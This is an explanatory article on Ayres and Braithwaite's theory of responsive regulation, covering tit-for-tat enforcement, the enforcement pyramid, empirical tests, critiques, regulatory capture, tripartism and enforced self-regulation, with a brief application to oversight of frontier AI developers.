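# Ayres and Braithwaite's Responsive Regulation and its use in AI governance

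## The 1992 book and the case for tit-for-tat enforcement

Under responsive regulation, how much a regulator intervenes depends on how the regulated firm or industry behaves. The regulator begins with advice and persuasion, gets tougher with firms that cheat, and eases off when they reform. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), and a few writers have since applied it to companies that develop artificial intelligence. Ayres is an American lawyer and economist. Braithwaite is an Australian criminologist who had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors around coal mines and nursing homes. The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, describes their book as combining Braithwaite's field data with Ayres's game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

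The book's subtitle, *Transcending the Deregulation Debate*, refers to a 1980s dispute between those who wanted strong state regulation of business and those who wanted the state to withdraw. Ayres and Braithwaite thought both sides had misread events (ch. 1, pp. 3-12). Under President Reagan, enforcement of the US Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27 per cent of its 1977 peak, but after a backlash it rose to 30 per cent above that peak by 1984. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and fifty-seven in his second. In Britain, the Thatcher government privatised telecommunications and promptly set up a new agency to oversee the private companies. Ayres and Braithwaite called this "regulatory flux". They argued that some regulation always comes from firms, industry associations and individual consciences, so the useful question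 is how the state can steer the mix.

Chapter 2 of Responsive Regulation recommends tit-for-tat enforcement, backed by an enforcement pyramid (a ranked set of responses) with sanctions at the top so severe that the regulator seldom needs them. Chapter 3 proposes tripartism, which gives a public interest group the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to enforce the law itself. Chapter 4 proposes enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. Chapter 5 argues for partial-industry intervention, in which the state regulates only one firm or a few. The regulated part of the industry then guards against private collusion, and the unregulated part limits the damage if the regulation is bad. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture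 and history (p. 5), so they offered none of these proposals as a universal recipe.

John Braithwaite and the social scientist Valerie Braithwaite later founded the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet), now the School of Regulation and Global Governance at the Australian National University. The forty-three chapters of *Regulatory Theory* (2017), edited by Peter Drahos, show how widely its researchers applied the ideas, in fields including tax havens, patient safety and restorative justice. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (2015), Mary Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite catalogued dozens of agencies that use some version of the approach, including the Australian tax office and the Dutch food safety authority. They did not evaluate whether it worked, and they cautioned that some agencies may have endorsed it only as an aspiration.

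### Deterrence, compliance and mixed motives

The argument for tit-for-tat starts from an older dispute about enforcement, whose two sides the sociologist Albert Reiss labelled "deterrence" and "compliance" in 1980. The deterrence side held that corporations obey the law only when they face tough sanctions, while the compliance side held that gentle persuasion works. Most scholars of regulation favoured deterrence and most regulators favoured compliance (p. 20). Scholars suspected capture, meaning that regulators had come to weigh the firms' interests as their own, and regulators thought that scholars had no idea how to get results. In practice persuasion dominated. Of ninety-six Australian agencies that Braithwaite had studied with Peter Grabosky, a third had brought no prosecutions in three years (p. 169).

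Braithwaite's fieldwork made him doubt both camps. Executives repeatedly told him that they cared about the law, professional ethics or their patients as well as money. He reports that this talk of responsibility quite often came to nothing. But he also found that profit-making nursing homes frequently agreed to expensive changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When he asked why, managers answered that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed (p. 24). Two proprietors of otherwise dismal homes kept caring, at a substantial loss, for residents whose money had run out (p. 28).

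Ayres and Braithwaite reject the economic argument that all this is indirect self-interest because honest people enjoy feeling honest. They answer that a notion of self-interest broad enough to include altruism no longer explains anything (p. 23). They add that, whatever first made a manager conscientious, an appeal to conscience will now influence that manager more than an appeal to money, which may even offend.

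Nursing homes also rank their motives differently. Some set a minimum standard of care and pursue profit only once they have met it, while many church and charitable homes give the best care they can while staying solvent. One person can also shift between motives. Over three days with one administrator, Braithwaite saw a caring self, a dictatorial self and an economically rational self (p. 31). Good inspectors knew how to make use of this. One told an administrator that they both wanted better care for the residents more than anything, but later admitted to Braithwaite that this was untrue. The inspector explained that such managers cared about money but could hardly say so to an inspector's face (p. 32).

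If firms contain both profit-seeking and law-abiding selves, a regulator with only one style will go wrong. Profit-seekers exploit an agency that only persuades, while an agency that mostly punishes insults people who were trying to comply, and some of them stop trying. Firms then share methods of legal resistance and hunt for loopholes, and the state responds with ever more specific rules. Punishment is also expensive, and a highly punitive mining inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines (p. 26). Where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules, the regulator has to rely on persuasion.

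Ayres and Braithwaite concede that their nursing home data cannot show how many firms are of each kind (p. 30). The figures they quote come from Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible (p. 26). This is one official's impression of a wartime programme, not a measurement. It does suggest that when a regulator punishes a cheat, it is mainly addressing the large majority of firms, which will obey unless obeying makes them look foolish.

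### Scholz's pollution game

A sceptic could still say that persuasion works only on firms with some good will to begin with. The political scientist John Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, showed that cooperation can survive without any. He assumed a firm that wants only to cut its costs and an agency that wants only to cut pollution. In each round the firm complies or evades, and the agency either cooperates, overlooking technical breaches, or insists on the letter of the rules. Neither knows in advance what the other will do. Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his figures (p. 61), which give the pollution removed each year and the firm's annual cost:

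| | Agency cooperates | Agency gets tough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2m | 125 tons, $4m |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1m | 75 tons, $3m |

Two of the four outcomes are loosely based on Californian cases that Scholz had investigated. In one district, a firm and its regulator agreed on production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) would have, and for less money. In another, legal battles delayed a firm's modernisation for several years, and the firm then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. The other two outcomes are hypothetical. A firm might exploit a flexible agency by overstating how much its cheap method achieves, or an agency might let a firm spend $1.5m on new methods and then demand the $2.5m scrubber as well. The figures are illustrative, and the book changes the pollutant to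 sulfur.

Suppose first that the two sides meet only once. The firm saves $1m by evading whatever the agency does, because it pays $1m instead of $2m if the agency is lenient, and $3m instead of $4m if the agency gets tough. The agency gains 25 tons by getting tough, whether or not the firm evades. So the firm evades, the agency gets tough, and they finish with 75 tons at a cost of $3m, although both would have preferred 100 tons at $2m. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

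Most regulators deal with the same firms repeatedly, which changes the payoff calculation. Under tit-for-tat enforcement, the agency cooperates until a firm evades the rules, then punishes it, then cooperates again once the firm complies. Whether evasion pays depends on how much the firm cares about the next round. Let d be the weight the firm puts on a dollar of cost one round from now, ranging from 0 if the next round does not matter to it to 1 if the next round matters as much as this one. The threshold above which evasion no longer pays can be calculated from the figures in the table.

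Take a firm that evades once and then goes back to complying. It saves $1m now. In the next round it complies while the agency punishes, so it pays $4m instead of $2m, and after that everything is as before. Evasion does not pay if the weighted loss is at least as large as the saving:

2d ≥ 1, so d ≥ 1/2.

A firm that evades for ever also saves $1m now, but it pays $3m instead of $2m in every later round. Those extra millions, weighted, add up to d + d² + d³ + …, which equals d/(1 − d). Evasion does not pay if

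d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, so again d ≥ 1/2.

These two checks are enough because the political scientist Robert Axelrod had proved that if neither constant evasion nor alternating between evasion and compliance can beat tit-for-tat, no other strategy can. A firm that alternates is repeating the single evasion, so the threshold is the same.

The same threshold applies to a firm that evaded last time and now faces a tough agency. It can keep evading at $3m a round, or it can comply, pay $4m once and then return to $2m. Complying costs an extra $1m now and saves $1m in each later round, which is worthwhile when d is at least 1/2. Reform depends on forgiveness in this model, because if the agency never forgave, compliance would cost $4m a round and evasion $3m, and no firm of this kind would reform.

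The weight d combines the ordinary discounting of future money with the chance that there will be another round (p. 167). A firm that discounts at 0.95 and sees a 90 per cent chance of meeting the regulator again has d = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and it complies. If the chance drops to 50 per cent, d = 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the firm evades. Scholz thought another round almost certain for any firm that stays in business. He assumed a cost of capital of 20 per cent a year, which he translated into a weight of 0.8, well above the threshold.

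Slow detection reduces that margin. Scholz models slower detection as longer rounds of the game. On his figure of 0.8 a year, the weight falls to 0.64 if discovery takes two years, 0.51 if it takes three and 0.41 if it takes four, at which point the threat no longer works. Agencies with few inspectors per site are the most vulnerable. Scholz cites a count of one OSHA inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy inspectorate had one for every 63.

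An agency can also undermine cooperation by demanding too much. If it raises its demands so that honest compliance costs $0.5m more, however the agency then behaves, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If compliance costs $1m more, the threshold reaches 1, and no firm that discounts the future at all will cooperate.

Apart from the algebra, the evidence for tit-for-tat came mainly from Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies submitted by game theorists played each other for about 200 rounds, and from laboratory experiments with people. Tit-for-tat did consistently well in both, but neither involved inspectors or factories. Scholz's basic model also assumes that each side learns at the end of every round exactly what the other did, which is information that few real agencies have.

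### A second route to the same advice

Scholz and Braithwaite recommend the same sequence of moves, although Scholz models the firm as having no conscience and Braithwaite thinks managers often have one. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a seminar paper of October 1989, Braithwaite treated this agreement as support for the approach, arguing that a theory is more likely to hold up if both the economic and the moral account of motivation lead to it.

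Scholz and Braithwaite justify each move in tit-for-tat differently. Starting with cooperation lets Scholz's agency collect the gains of mutual cooperation from the first round; for Braithwaite, it avoids insulting managers who meant to comply anyway. Punishment lowers the payoff from evasion in Scholz's game. For Braithwaite, it also strengthens law-abiding people inside the firm against their colleagues and reassures honest competitors that the system is fair. Forgiveness gives Scholz's firm a financial reason to return to compliance. For Braithwaite, it builds commitment, because the regulator treats the reformed firm as if its responsible self had been the real one all along (p. 27). An inspector who follows tit-for-tat therefore doesn't need to know which kind of firm they are dealing with before deciding how to begin.

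The two theories agree, but both could be wrong about how firms react, and Braithwaite himself said it remained to be seen whether the result was empirically robust. They also differ on the effects of an undeserved punishment. In Scholz's game, the firm loses money. If Braithwaite is right about resentment, the agency may also lose the firm's goodwill, and returning to friendly inspections will not necessarily restore it.

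Ayres and Braithwaite allow two exceptions to their advice (p. 30). One is the single encounter, such as when a foreigner breaks customs law on one visit. Many frauds are similar. With no next round, d is zero, and anyone who cares only about profit will cheat every time. Even so, they do not recommend automatic punishment. The state has the resources for that only with the most serious offences, and for lesser ones it may do better to seek voluntary repair from offenders who respect the law.

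The other exception is the firm that responds to neither conscience nor cost. Braithwaite never met one in his nursing home research, but regulators told him of proprietors who so resented taking instructions from the government that they let it close them down. Fines don't work on such people, so the regulator needs incapacitation, a sanction that makes further violations impossible, such as revoking the licence or moving the residents out. Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that these firms are too rare, and too hard to recognise in advance, to justify giving up persuasion as the first step. But they also expect these firms to do the most damage, so they want the law to keep incapacitating sanctions available to the regulator.

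## The enforcement pyramid and the severe sanction kept in reserve

In Scholz's game an agency can only be lenient or tough. Real agencies have more choices, and Chapter 2 of Responsive Regulation arranges them in an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of licence at the top (pp. 35-36). The width of each layer represents its share of enforcement.

Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home is tying residents to their chairs to save on staff. The inspector first explains the harm and asks the manager to stop. If nothing changes, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty (a fine that requires no criminal conviction), then brings a criminal prosecution. If the home still does not comply, the agency suspends its licence and finally revokes it. The manager can stop the escalation at any step by complying, and the agency then returns to milder measures.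 Ayres and Braithwaite offer these six steps only as an example. They thought the sequence might suit nursing homes, workplace safety or environmental regulation, but not banking.

### Why one drastic sanction is not enough

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency is weak if its only effective power is to close a firm down. A broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it over an ordinary breach, because the public and politicians would not accept it. The station knows this and can ignore the threat. Criminal justice has the same problem. Juries that think death is too harsh a penalty for rape will not convict, and many police officers will not arrest drunk drivers if prison is mandatory (p. 36).

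The book illustrates the point with five offences, A to E, in rising order of seriousness, and a law that provides only two punishments, X and Y (p. 37). The community considers X and Y suitable for offences C and D. Both are too harsh for A and B, so the agency has no acceptable way to punish those. A firm bold enough to commit E may gain more than it would lose from either punishment, because both are too mild for that offence. The agency therefore needs at least three more sanctions to cover A, B and E.

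A longer list of sanctions also makes the agency harder to predict. A firm that faces one drastic penalty has only one probability to estimate, and it can safely assume that probability is near zero. When there are several penalties, some more likely than others, even a large company with excellent lawyers will find it expensive to work out what it is risking, which gives the agency room to bluff.

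Escalation also discourages stalling. Langbein and Kerwin showed in 1985 that when firms can negotiate over enforcement, they often do better to hold out than to comply at once, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. In an invented example, a firm must buy a $1m filter and can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, so each year of delay is worth $100,000. If the penalty is a flat $50,000 a year, the firm gains $50,000 a year by holding out. If the penalty starts at $50,000 and doubles each year, the firm gains nothing from the second year of delay and loses $100,000 in the third. It still profits from the first year, so rising penalties alone shorten the delay but do not eliminate it. Ayres and Braithwaite would also have the firm inspected more often and let trade unions monitor it, which makes the early steps less comfortable (p. 38).

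### A second pyramid for the whole industry

The pyramid of regulatory strategies applies the same logic to an entire industry (pp. 38-40). The base is self-regulation, where the state negotiates a goal with the industry and leaves firms to decide how to reach it. If firms abuse that freedom, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, which makes each firm's own rules binding. The next level is command regulation with discretionary punishment, where the state writes the rules and officials decide when to punish, and at the top level punishment is automatic.

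Ayres and Braithwaite compare the top level of the pyramid to an army that burns the bridges behind it. The enemy knows the army can't retreat, so it believes the threat to fight. But each step up the pyramid makes regulation more rigid and adversarial, so the state would rather signal that it is willing to escalate than actually escalate. The signal works partly through trade associations, because an association that fears stricter rules for everyone has a reason to discipline a member whose conduct might lead to them.

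### The benign big gun

A benign big gun is a regulator that has very severe powers and almost never uses them. The idea came from Braithwaite and Grabosky's study of ninety-six Australian agencies, which grouped them statistically by how they enforced the law. One group combined enormous powers with very gentle behaviour (p. 40). The Reserve Bank could take over banks and seize gold, the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at extraordinary cost. These agencies hardly ever used such powers or prosecuted anyone. Commentators called the Tribunal's method "regulation by raised eyebrows".

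From this, Ayres and Braithwaite hypothesized that the more severe an agency's harshest sanction, the more of its work it can do by persuasion. They conceded that the data could not measure how effective the ninety-six agencies were, so the study shows only that severe powers and gentle enforcement went together. Firms may have complied because they feared those powers, but the same pattern would appear if the agencies were captured by the industries they regulated, or if ministers would never have let them use those powers.

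The book also argues that a severe threat makes milder punishments cheap for the regulator, because firms will help carry them out (pp. 43-44). The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded the brokerage E. F. Hutton and the oil company Gulf to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct and on which senior managers should be dismissed or demoted. A firm accepts this because refusing would move it up the pyramid to a harsher sanction.

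What firms believe about an agency may matter more than its actual powers. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found in 1984 that the fines behind their threats were tiny. The inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of appearing in court, and presented enforcement as a process that would inevitably end badly for the firm unless it complied (p. 45). Ayres and Braithwaite call this an "image of invincibility" and compare it to that of a sheepdog, which controls a flock of larger animals and rarely bites.

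Such an image is fragile. A litigious firm can call a weak agency's bluff, and a strong agency can lose its reputation the first time it tries to use its most severe sanction and fails. In 1987 the chairman of the Broadcasting Tribunal complained that gaps in the legislation had made it "a toothless tiger", and the phrase made headlines. The Tribunal still had severe powers in other matters, but Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether the industry still believed in them (p. 46). They had no evidence either way and called for research.

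Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to keep threats in the background. They imagine a taxpayer, Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat, then of trouble with the tax office, and then of being an honest person, without ever calculating the odds (pp. 47-48). A month later, an auditor treats Smith's innocent mistake as fraud and threatens punishment, and Smith then cares only about winning. If the auditor had assumed good faith, Smith would probably have apologised and paid. In their view, the US workplace safety agency OSHA did the opposite of what they recommend, constantly imposing tiny fines with no severe sanction in reserve (p. 49).

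The psychology Ayres and Braithwaite cite comes largely from experiments on children and college students. More than fifty studies had found that conspicuous rewards, surveillance or deadlines often weaken people's motivation once the pressure is gone (p. 49). Applying these findings to companies is a large inference. The findings are also hard to reconcile with the big gun, since they support using the mildest pressure that works. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this and answer that well-meaning managers need never think about the gun (p. 50). That depends on inspectors keeping it out of those managers' sight while making sure would-be cheats remember it.

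### Tests of the whole strategy

Few researchers have tested responsive regulation as a complete strategy. The broadest survey of these tests is Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), part of a blog series about regulatory practice. According to the first post in the series, the search began with 1,012 journal articles and ended with 65 that assessed performance, 30 of them directly. Those 30 covered 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials applied it and what other reforms were under way.

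The successes ranged from substantially higher tax revenue in Florida to modestly better compliance with human rights standards among clothing manufacturers. Half of the favourable results and all of the unfavourable or unclear ones came without numbers, so nobody can calculate an average effect. Many of the researchers also studied a regime within five years of its introduction, which may be too soon. The count of eight against six is weak evidence that the strategy generally works or that it generally fails.

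Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, examined whether regulators actually behave as the theory describes. They measured businesses' perceptions of how an enforcement agency reacted to them during an investigation, and how they reacted in return. They found little tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, and none that it improved attitudes. They also looked at a more conciliatory kind of responsiveness, based on restorative justice, in which the parties discuss the harm and how to repair it. This improved attitudes but not behaviour. The theory predicts that a regulator using both approaches should get both benefits, but a study of a regulator that rarely practises tit-for-tat cannot test this.

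In another article, on Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, Parker and Nielsen came closer to a favourable result. They found that firms which saw the ACCC as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it. But only a minority of firms saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator. Both articles rely on businesses' perceptions, and a firm with a good attitude may be more willing to call its regulator fair.

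The Australian Taxation Office adopted the strategy on a large scale. Shover, Job and Carroll, in *Organisational capacity for responsive regulation*, describe how the office first tried its Compliance Model on small building and construction firms, during a drive against undeclared cash income that began in 1997. The model is an enforcement pyramid that starts with education and dialogue and rises through audits to prosecution and prison. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, explains that tax officers were to consider how willing an offender was to make amends, as well as how serious the offence was. Tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor Leste and Pennsylvania adapted the model.

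Its adoption elsewhere is evidence that it was appealing, not that it raised more tax. It also proved hard to put into practice. Valerie Braithwaite recounts a study by Vivienne Waller of unannounced visits to used-car dealers. The official purpose was to check registration details and build a cooperative relationship, but officers did not know whether they should also look for signs of evasion. The dealers doubted the stated purpose because the government already had the details. The tax office then acted on suspicions raised by the visits, which was not the purpose it had given the dealers.

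### Tests of single parts

There is stronger evidence for some of the components. In *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, Scholz (1991) compared OSHA enforcement across US states and found that enforcement reduced workplace injuries more where it was cooperative, but that the policy's intended beneficiaries opposed and sabotaged cooperation. The injury result supports the pyramid's cooperative base, but Scholz did not test whether escalating to harsher sanctions works. States that cooperate with firms may also differ in other ways that affect injuries.

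*Can Government Facilitate Cooperation* followed 6,842 plants from 1979 to 1985 and found that routine OSHA inspections reduced injuries only when inspectors imposed penalties. Inspections that began with a worker's complaint reduced injuries with or without a penalty, perhaps because the complaint showed managers that their workers no longer trusted them. Persuasion alone was therefore not enough in routine inspections, but this finding is a poor guide to what a series of rising penalties would have done.

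In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the measures used singly, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study and how the effect was measured. The finding is evidence against relying on punishment alone, but it supports the pyramid only indirectly, because a study of inspections or fines does not test whether the order of responses matters. Schell-Busey and colleagues related their policy advice to responsive regulation and asked researchers to define corporate crime more consistently and to evaluate specific programmes.

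The evaluation organisation 3ie lists the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues in its evidence map with a confidence level of "low". John Braithwaite cites the review on his website as evidence that responsive regulation is effective, but his published response at the time, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), was more guarded. He praised the reviewers' diligence and the number of useful studies they had found, but noted that these studies had limits for most of the tests.

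### Criticisms, replies and later pyramids

A regulator using persuasion at the base of the pyramid needs something to appeal to, such as a firm's belief that the offence is wrong. In 2006 Christine Parker described a "compliance trap", which a regulator enters when there is no political support for treating the law it enforces as morally serious. She studied the ACCC's campaign against cartels. If the regulator treats price-fixing as wrongdoing, executives who see nothing wrong with it feel unfairly stigmatised, and businesses lobby to restrain the agency. If the regulator avoids moral judgement, firms can treat the penalty as one more cost and never come to believe in the law.

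In *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, Gezelius (2019) draws on earlier theory and ethnographic research to hypothesise that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where people morally support the content of the law, accept the lawmakers' authority, and agree with how the law assigns blame. Without that agreement, an inspector who escalates up the pyramid may punish people who think they have done nothing wrong, which would weaken any support the law had. *Regulatory Frontlines* reports some supporting observations, including a warning from a Dutch study of food inspection that harsh enforcement could make sceptical firms more sceptical. Firms also tended to see inspectors as harsher than the inspectors intended to be.

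In *Regulatory Capitalism* (2008), John Braithwaite writes that when it is doubtful that a law is just, the conversation at the base of the pyramid should be mainly about the law itself. This is a reasonable answer for a legislature that is willing to listen, but it gives less help to an inspector who has to enforce the law as it stands.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, drew on about fifty interviews at the British environment department for a broader critique. They point out that some agencies meet the same firm too rarely to escalate step by step, while others lack intermediate sanctions or have a top sanction too drastic to use. Several regulators may also share responsibility for one firm and send it conflicting messages. The pyramid is a theory of how to respond to known violations, so it is of little use when an inspectorate's main difficulty is finding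 out who has broken the rules. This is the case in fishing, where boats move around, land their catch at many sites and under-report it.

Baldwin and Black want regulators to respond to five things besides a firm's compliance record: how people in the firm work and think, the institutions around the regulator, how regulatory tools interact, the regulator's own results, and changes in any of these. They acknowledge the worry that this is too much analysis for an agency with limited time and money. The pyramid is cruder but easier for inspectors to remember.

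They also relay legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection about fairness. Because the regulator's response depends on how far a firm cooperates, a cooperative firm that causes widespread harm may be treated leniently, while an uncooperative one is punished severely for a minor offence. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that discretion needs limits, including appeals to independent courts and legal maximums for each offence (p. 53), but these limits prevent only excessive punishment, not excessive leniency.

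For dangerous industries, the most important objection concerns catastrophic risk. Baldwin and Black argue that if the first violation could kill thousands of people, a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. Braithwaite replies that starting at the base is a presumption, which he would apply even to the operator of a nuclear plant but would override for compelling reasons. Under his 2008 principles, regulators should jump to coercion when a quick diagnosis suggests that this will take less force overall than a series of failed steps. For example, a plant manager who lacks the engineering knowledge to run the plant safely must be removed, because neither persuasion nor fines will supply that knowledge. This reply removes the contradiction but depends heavily on the diagnosis, and Ayres and Braithwaite conceded in their 1992 book that the worst firms are hard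 to recognise in advance.

Braithwaite has also added two pyramids to the original pair. One, the pyramid of supports, rewards and builds on what firms do well, while the enforcement pyramid deals with what they do badly. It is meant to get industry leaders to raise their own standards and then pull the laggards up.

The other addition is the pyramid of networked escalation, which Peter Drahos first developed for regulators too weak to escalate on their own. Such a regulator enlists more and stronger partners at each step instead of imposing harsher sanctions. A securities regulator in a poor country might have a multinational accounting firm report on a client's compliance and then monitor how the client corrects any problems. In the chemicals industry, where the state cannot regularly visit hundreds of small firms, the industry's Responsible Care scheme makes large companies answerable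 for how their suppliers and customers handle chemicals. British nursing home inspectorates had few powers and little money, but they published scathing reports online, and banks became reluctant to lend to the homes. The method works only if the regulator can find a partner with its own reason to act, as the banks had.

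## Rules written by firms and watched by outside groups

Tit-for-tat enforcement works best when a regulator deals with the same few firms year after year. Ayres and Braithwaite open Chapter 3 by admitting that capture and corruption grow in the same conditions (pp. 54-56). In the study of ninety-six Australian agencies, those that seldom prosecuted tended to oversee a small number of companies in one industry. They sent the same inspectors back to the same companies and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. An inspector and a manager who know each other well can agree on sensible solutions, but they can also find out, at little risk, whether the other would accept a corrupt bargain. Police corruption is more likely in squads that deal with gambling and prostitution, where officers meet the same lawbreakers for years, than in squads that investigate burglaries.

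The usual precautions are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion. Both hinder cooperation, because a new inspector who must follow the rulebook cannot accept a cheaper and better way of cutting pollution.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, present the same dilemma. There are few of them, and they recruit from the same pool of experts as the bodies that oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state emergency office that collects safety reports under that law. Such moves spread expertise, but they also create close ties that make capture easier.

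### Good and bad capture

Ayres and Braithwaite extend Scholz's game to show that capture can do good as well as harm (pp. 63-68). They give the firm and the agency the same set of payoffs. A side that exploits a cooperative opponent gets T, the temptation payoff, and the side it exploits gets S, the sucker payoff. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If the firm evades and the agency gets tough, each gets the punishment payoff P. Take the invented values T = 4, R = 3, P = 1.5 and S = 0, with the firm's payoff first in each cell:

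| | Agency cooperates | Agency gets tough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A captured agency gives weight a to the firm's payoff and 1 − a to its own. It is independent when a = 0 and considers only the firm's payoff when a = 1.

Suppose the firm evades. The agency gets P if it is tough, and a mixture of T and S if it is lenient. It tolerates the cheating if

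aT + (1 − a)S > P, so a > (P − S)/(T − S) = 1.5/4 = 0.375.

Now suppose the firm complies. The agency could still overreach by getting tough anyway. It stops doing so if

aS + (1 − a)T < R, so a > (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/4 = 0.25.

The effect of capture depends on how the firm and the agency behaved before it. In inefficient capture they were cooperating, but the firm starts to cheat because the agency no longer punishes it, and the total payoff falls from 6 to 4. In zero-sum capture the firm was already cheating, and the agency stops punishing it. Ayres and Braithwaite expect that the community will usually lose more than the firm gains, though in the example the total rises from 3 to 4. Zero-sum capture is still unfair, because cheats do better than honest competitors at the expense of people who breathe the pollution.

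Efficient capture turns mutual hostility into mutual cooperation, which raises the total payoff from 3 to 6. This gain is possible because the independent agency in the model ignores the costs it imposes on the firm. An agency that gives those costs a weight of 0.3 keeps its agreements but still punishes cheats. At 0.4 it stops punishing them, and the firm will take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite want to widen the safe range of weights through training and through professional disapproval of inspectors who punish cooperative firms or spare cheats (p. 68).

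Capturing an agency takes money and time, whether through written submissions, friendships or bribes. Cheating a captured agency earns the firm T − P = 2.5 more than mutual defection does. If the firm must spend 1 to capture each body that can enforce the law, capturing the agency alone brings a profit of 1.5. If two outside groups can also enforce the law, the firm must spend 3 to capture all three bodies, and it loses 0.5.

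This argument assumes that firms have to pay to capture officials. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that officials may go easy on companies because they dislike conflict or already believe that what is good for big business is good for the country (pp. 79-80). The firm pays nothing in either case. An outside group can still make up for an official who avoids conflict by suing, but it helps less if its own members share the official's belief about big business.

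### Tripartism and its risks

Tripartism gives a public interest group access to the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the same power to sue or prosecute as the regulator (pp. 57-58). In the simplest version, the state picks one group for each area of regulation, and the group elects its own negotiator. The group may have interests of its own. For example, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could press for better-made cars, and flour millers could challenge inflated wheat prices.

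In a unionised factory, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector, question managers at the closing meeting and receive a copy of the report. If the inspector failed to act on a serious danger, the representative could take the company to court. This would give both the inspector and the company a reason to listen to the representative during negotiations. Legal rights are of little use to people who cannot afford lawyers or technical advice, so the state would pay for some of this help (p. 59).

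Outside groups can be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to guard against this, because any body appointed to watch the groups would itself need watching (p. 57). If all members can find out what deals their leaders have made, they can vote out a leader who has sold out, or leave and start a rival group. Having more groups also makes it more likely that one includes someone like the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, whom no sensible company would try to bribe (p. 73).

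Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about zealous groups that punish cooperating firms for minor breaches. A single group could destroy a good working relationship between a regulator and a firm by going to court, so adding groups makes both efficient and harmful capture harder. Group leaders may also attract more members and donations by fighting than by settling. Scholz's 1991 study found that labour involvement made safety enforcement less effective.

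They answer that groups become zealous because others shut them out. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying has good reason to be tough (p. 77). With the payoffs above and a 90 per cent chance that the firm is complying, toughness is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.75 to the group, while leniency is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Toughness is worth more whatever the probability, so in a single round it is also the better choice for a group that knows exactly what the firm did. Information makes a group more reasonable only if it will meet the firm again and can reward good behaviour, which is why a permanent seat in the negotiations matters. A zealous group that sued would also have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the regulator.

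Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" (p. 54). They propose testing it first in nursing homes, because they think no group would be harder to empower than the residents (p. 99). They accept that most elected safety representatives would not take enforcement action against their own employer (p. 84), so weak groups may be a more common problem than zealous ones.

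### Enforced self-regulation

Under enforced self-regulation, companies write rules to suit their own circumstances, and the state approves and enforces those rules (ch. 4, p. 106). The regulatory agency can send back rules that are too weak, and public interest groups can comment at this stage. The company then sets up an internal compliance group to do most of the inspecting, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and strict. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

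This approach is attractive mainly because companies can inspect themselves more thoroughly than the state can. At one Australian pharmaceutical plant, the government sent one inspector for one day a year. The American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for more than a week each time (p. 104). A company can also slip weak samples into its own laboratory to see whether staff notice, which government inspectors had no legal power to do. Rules for a single firm are also quicker to change. When researchers discover a new hazard, most firms can adopt new rules while the agency is still arguing with the rest (p. 111).

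Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no industry that used the whole model, but they found parts of it in several. American coal companies wrote their own roof-support plans, which the government approved and enforced. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for failing to follow an approved plan (p. 117).

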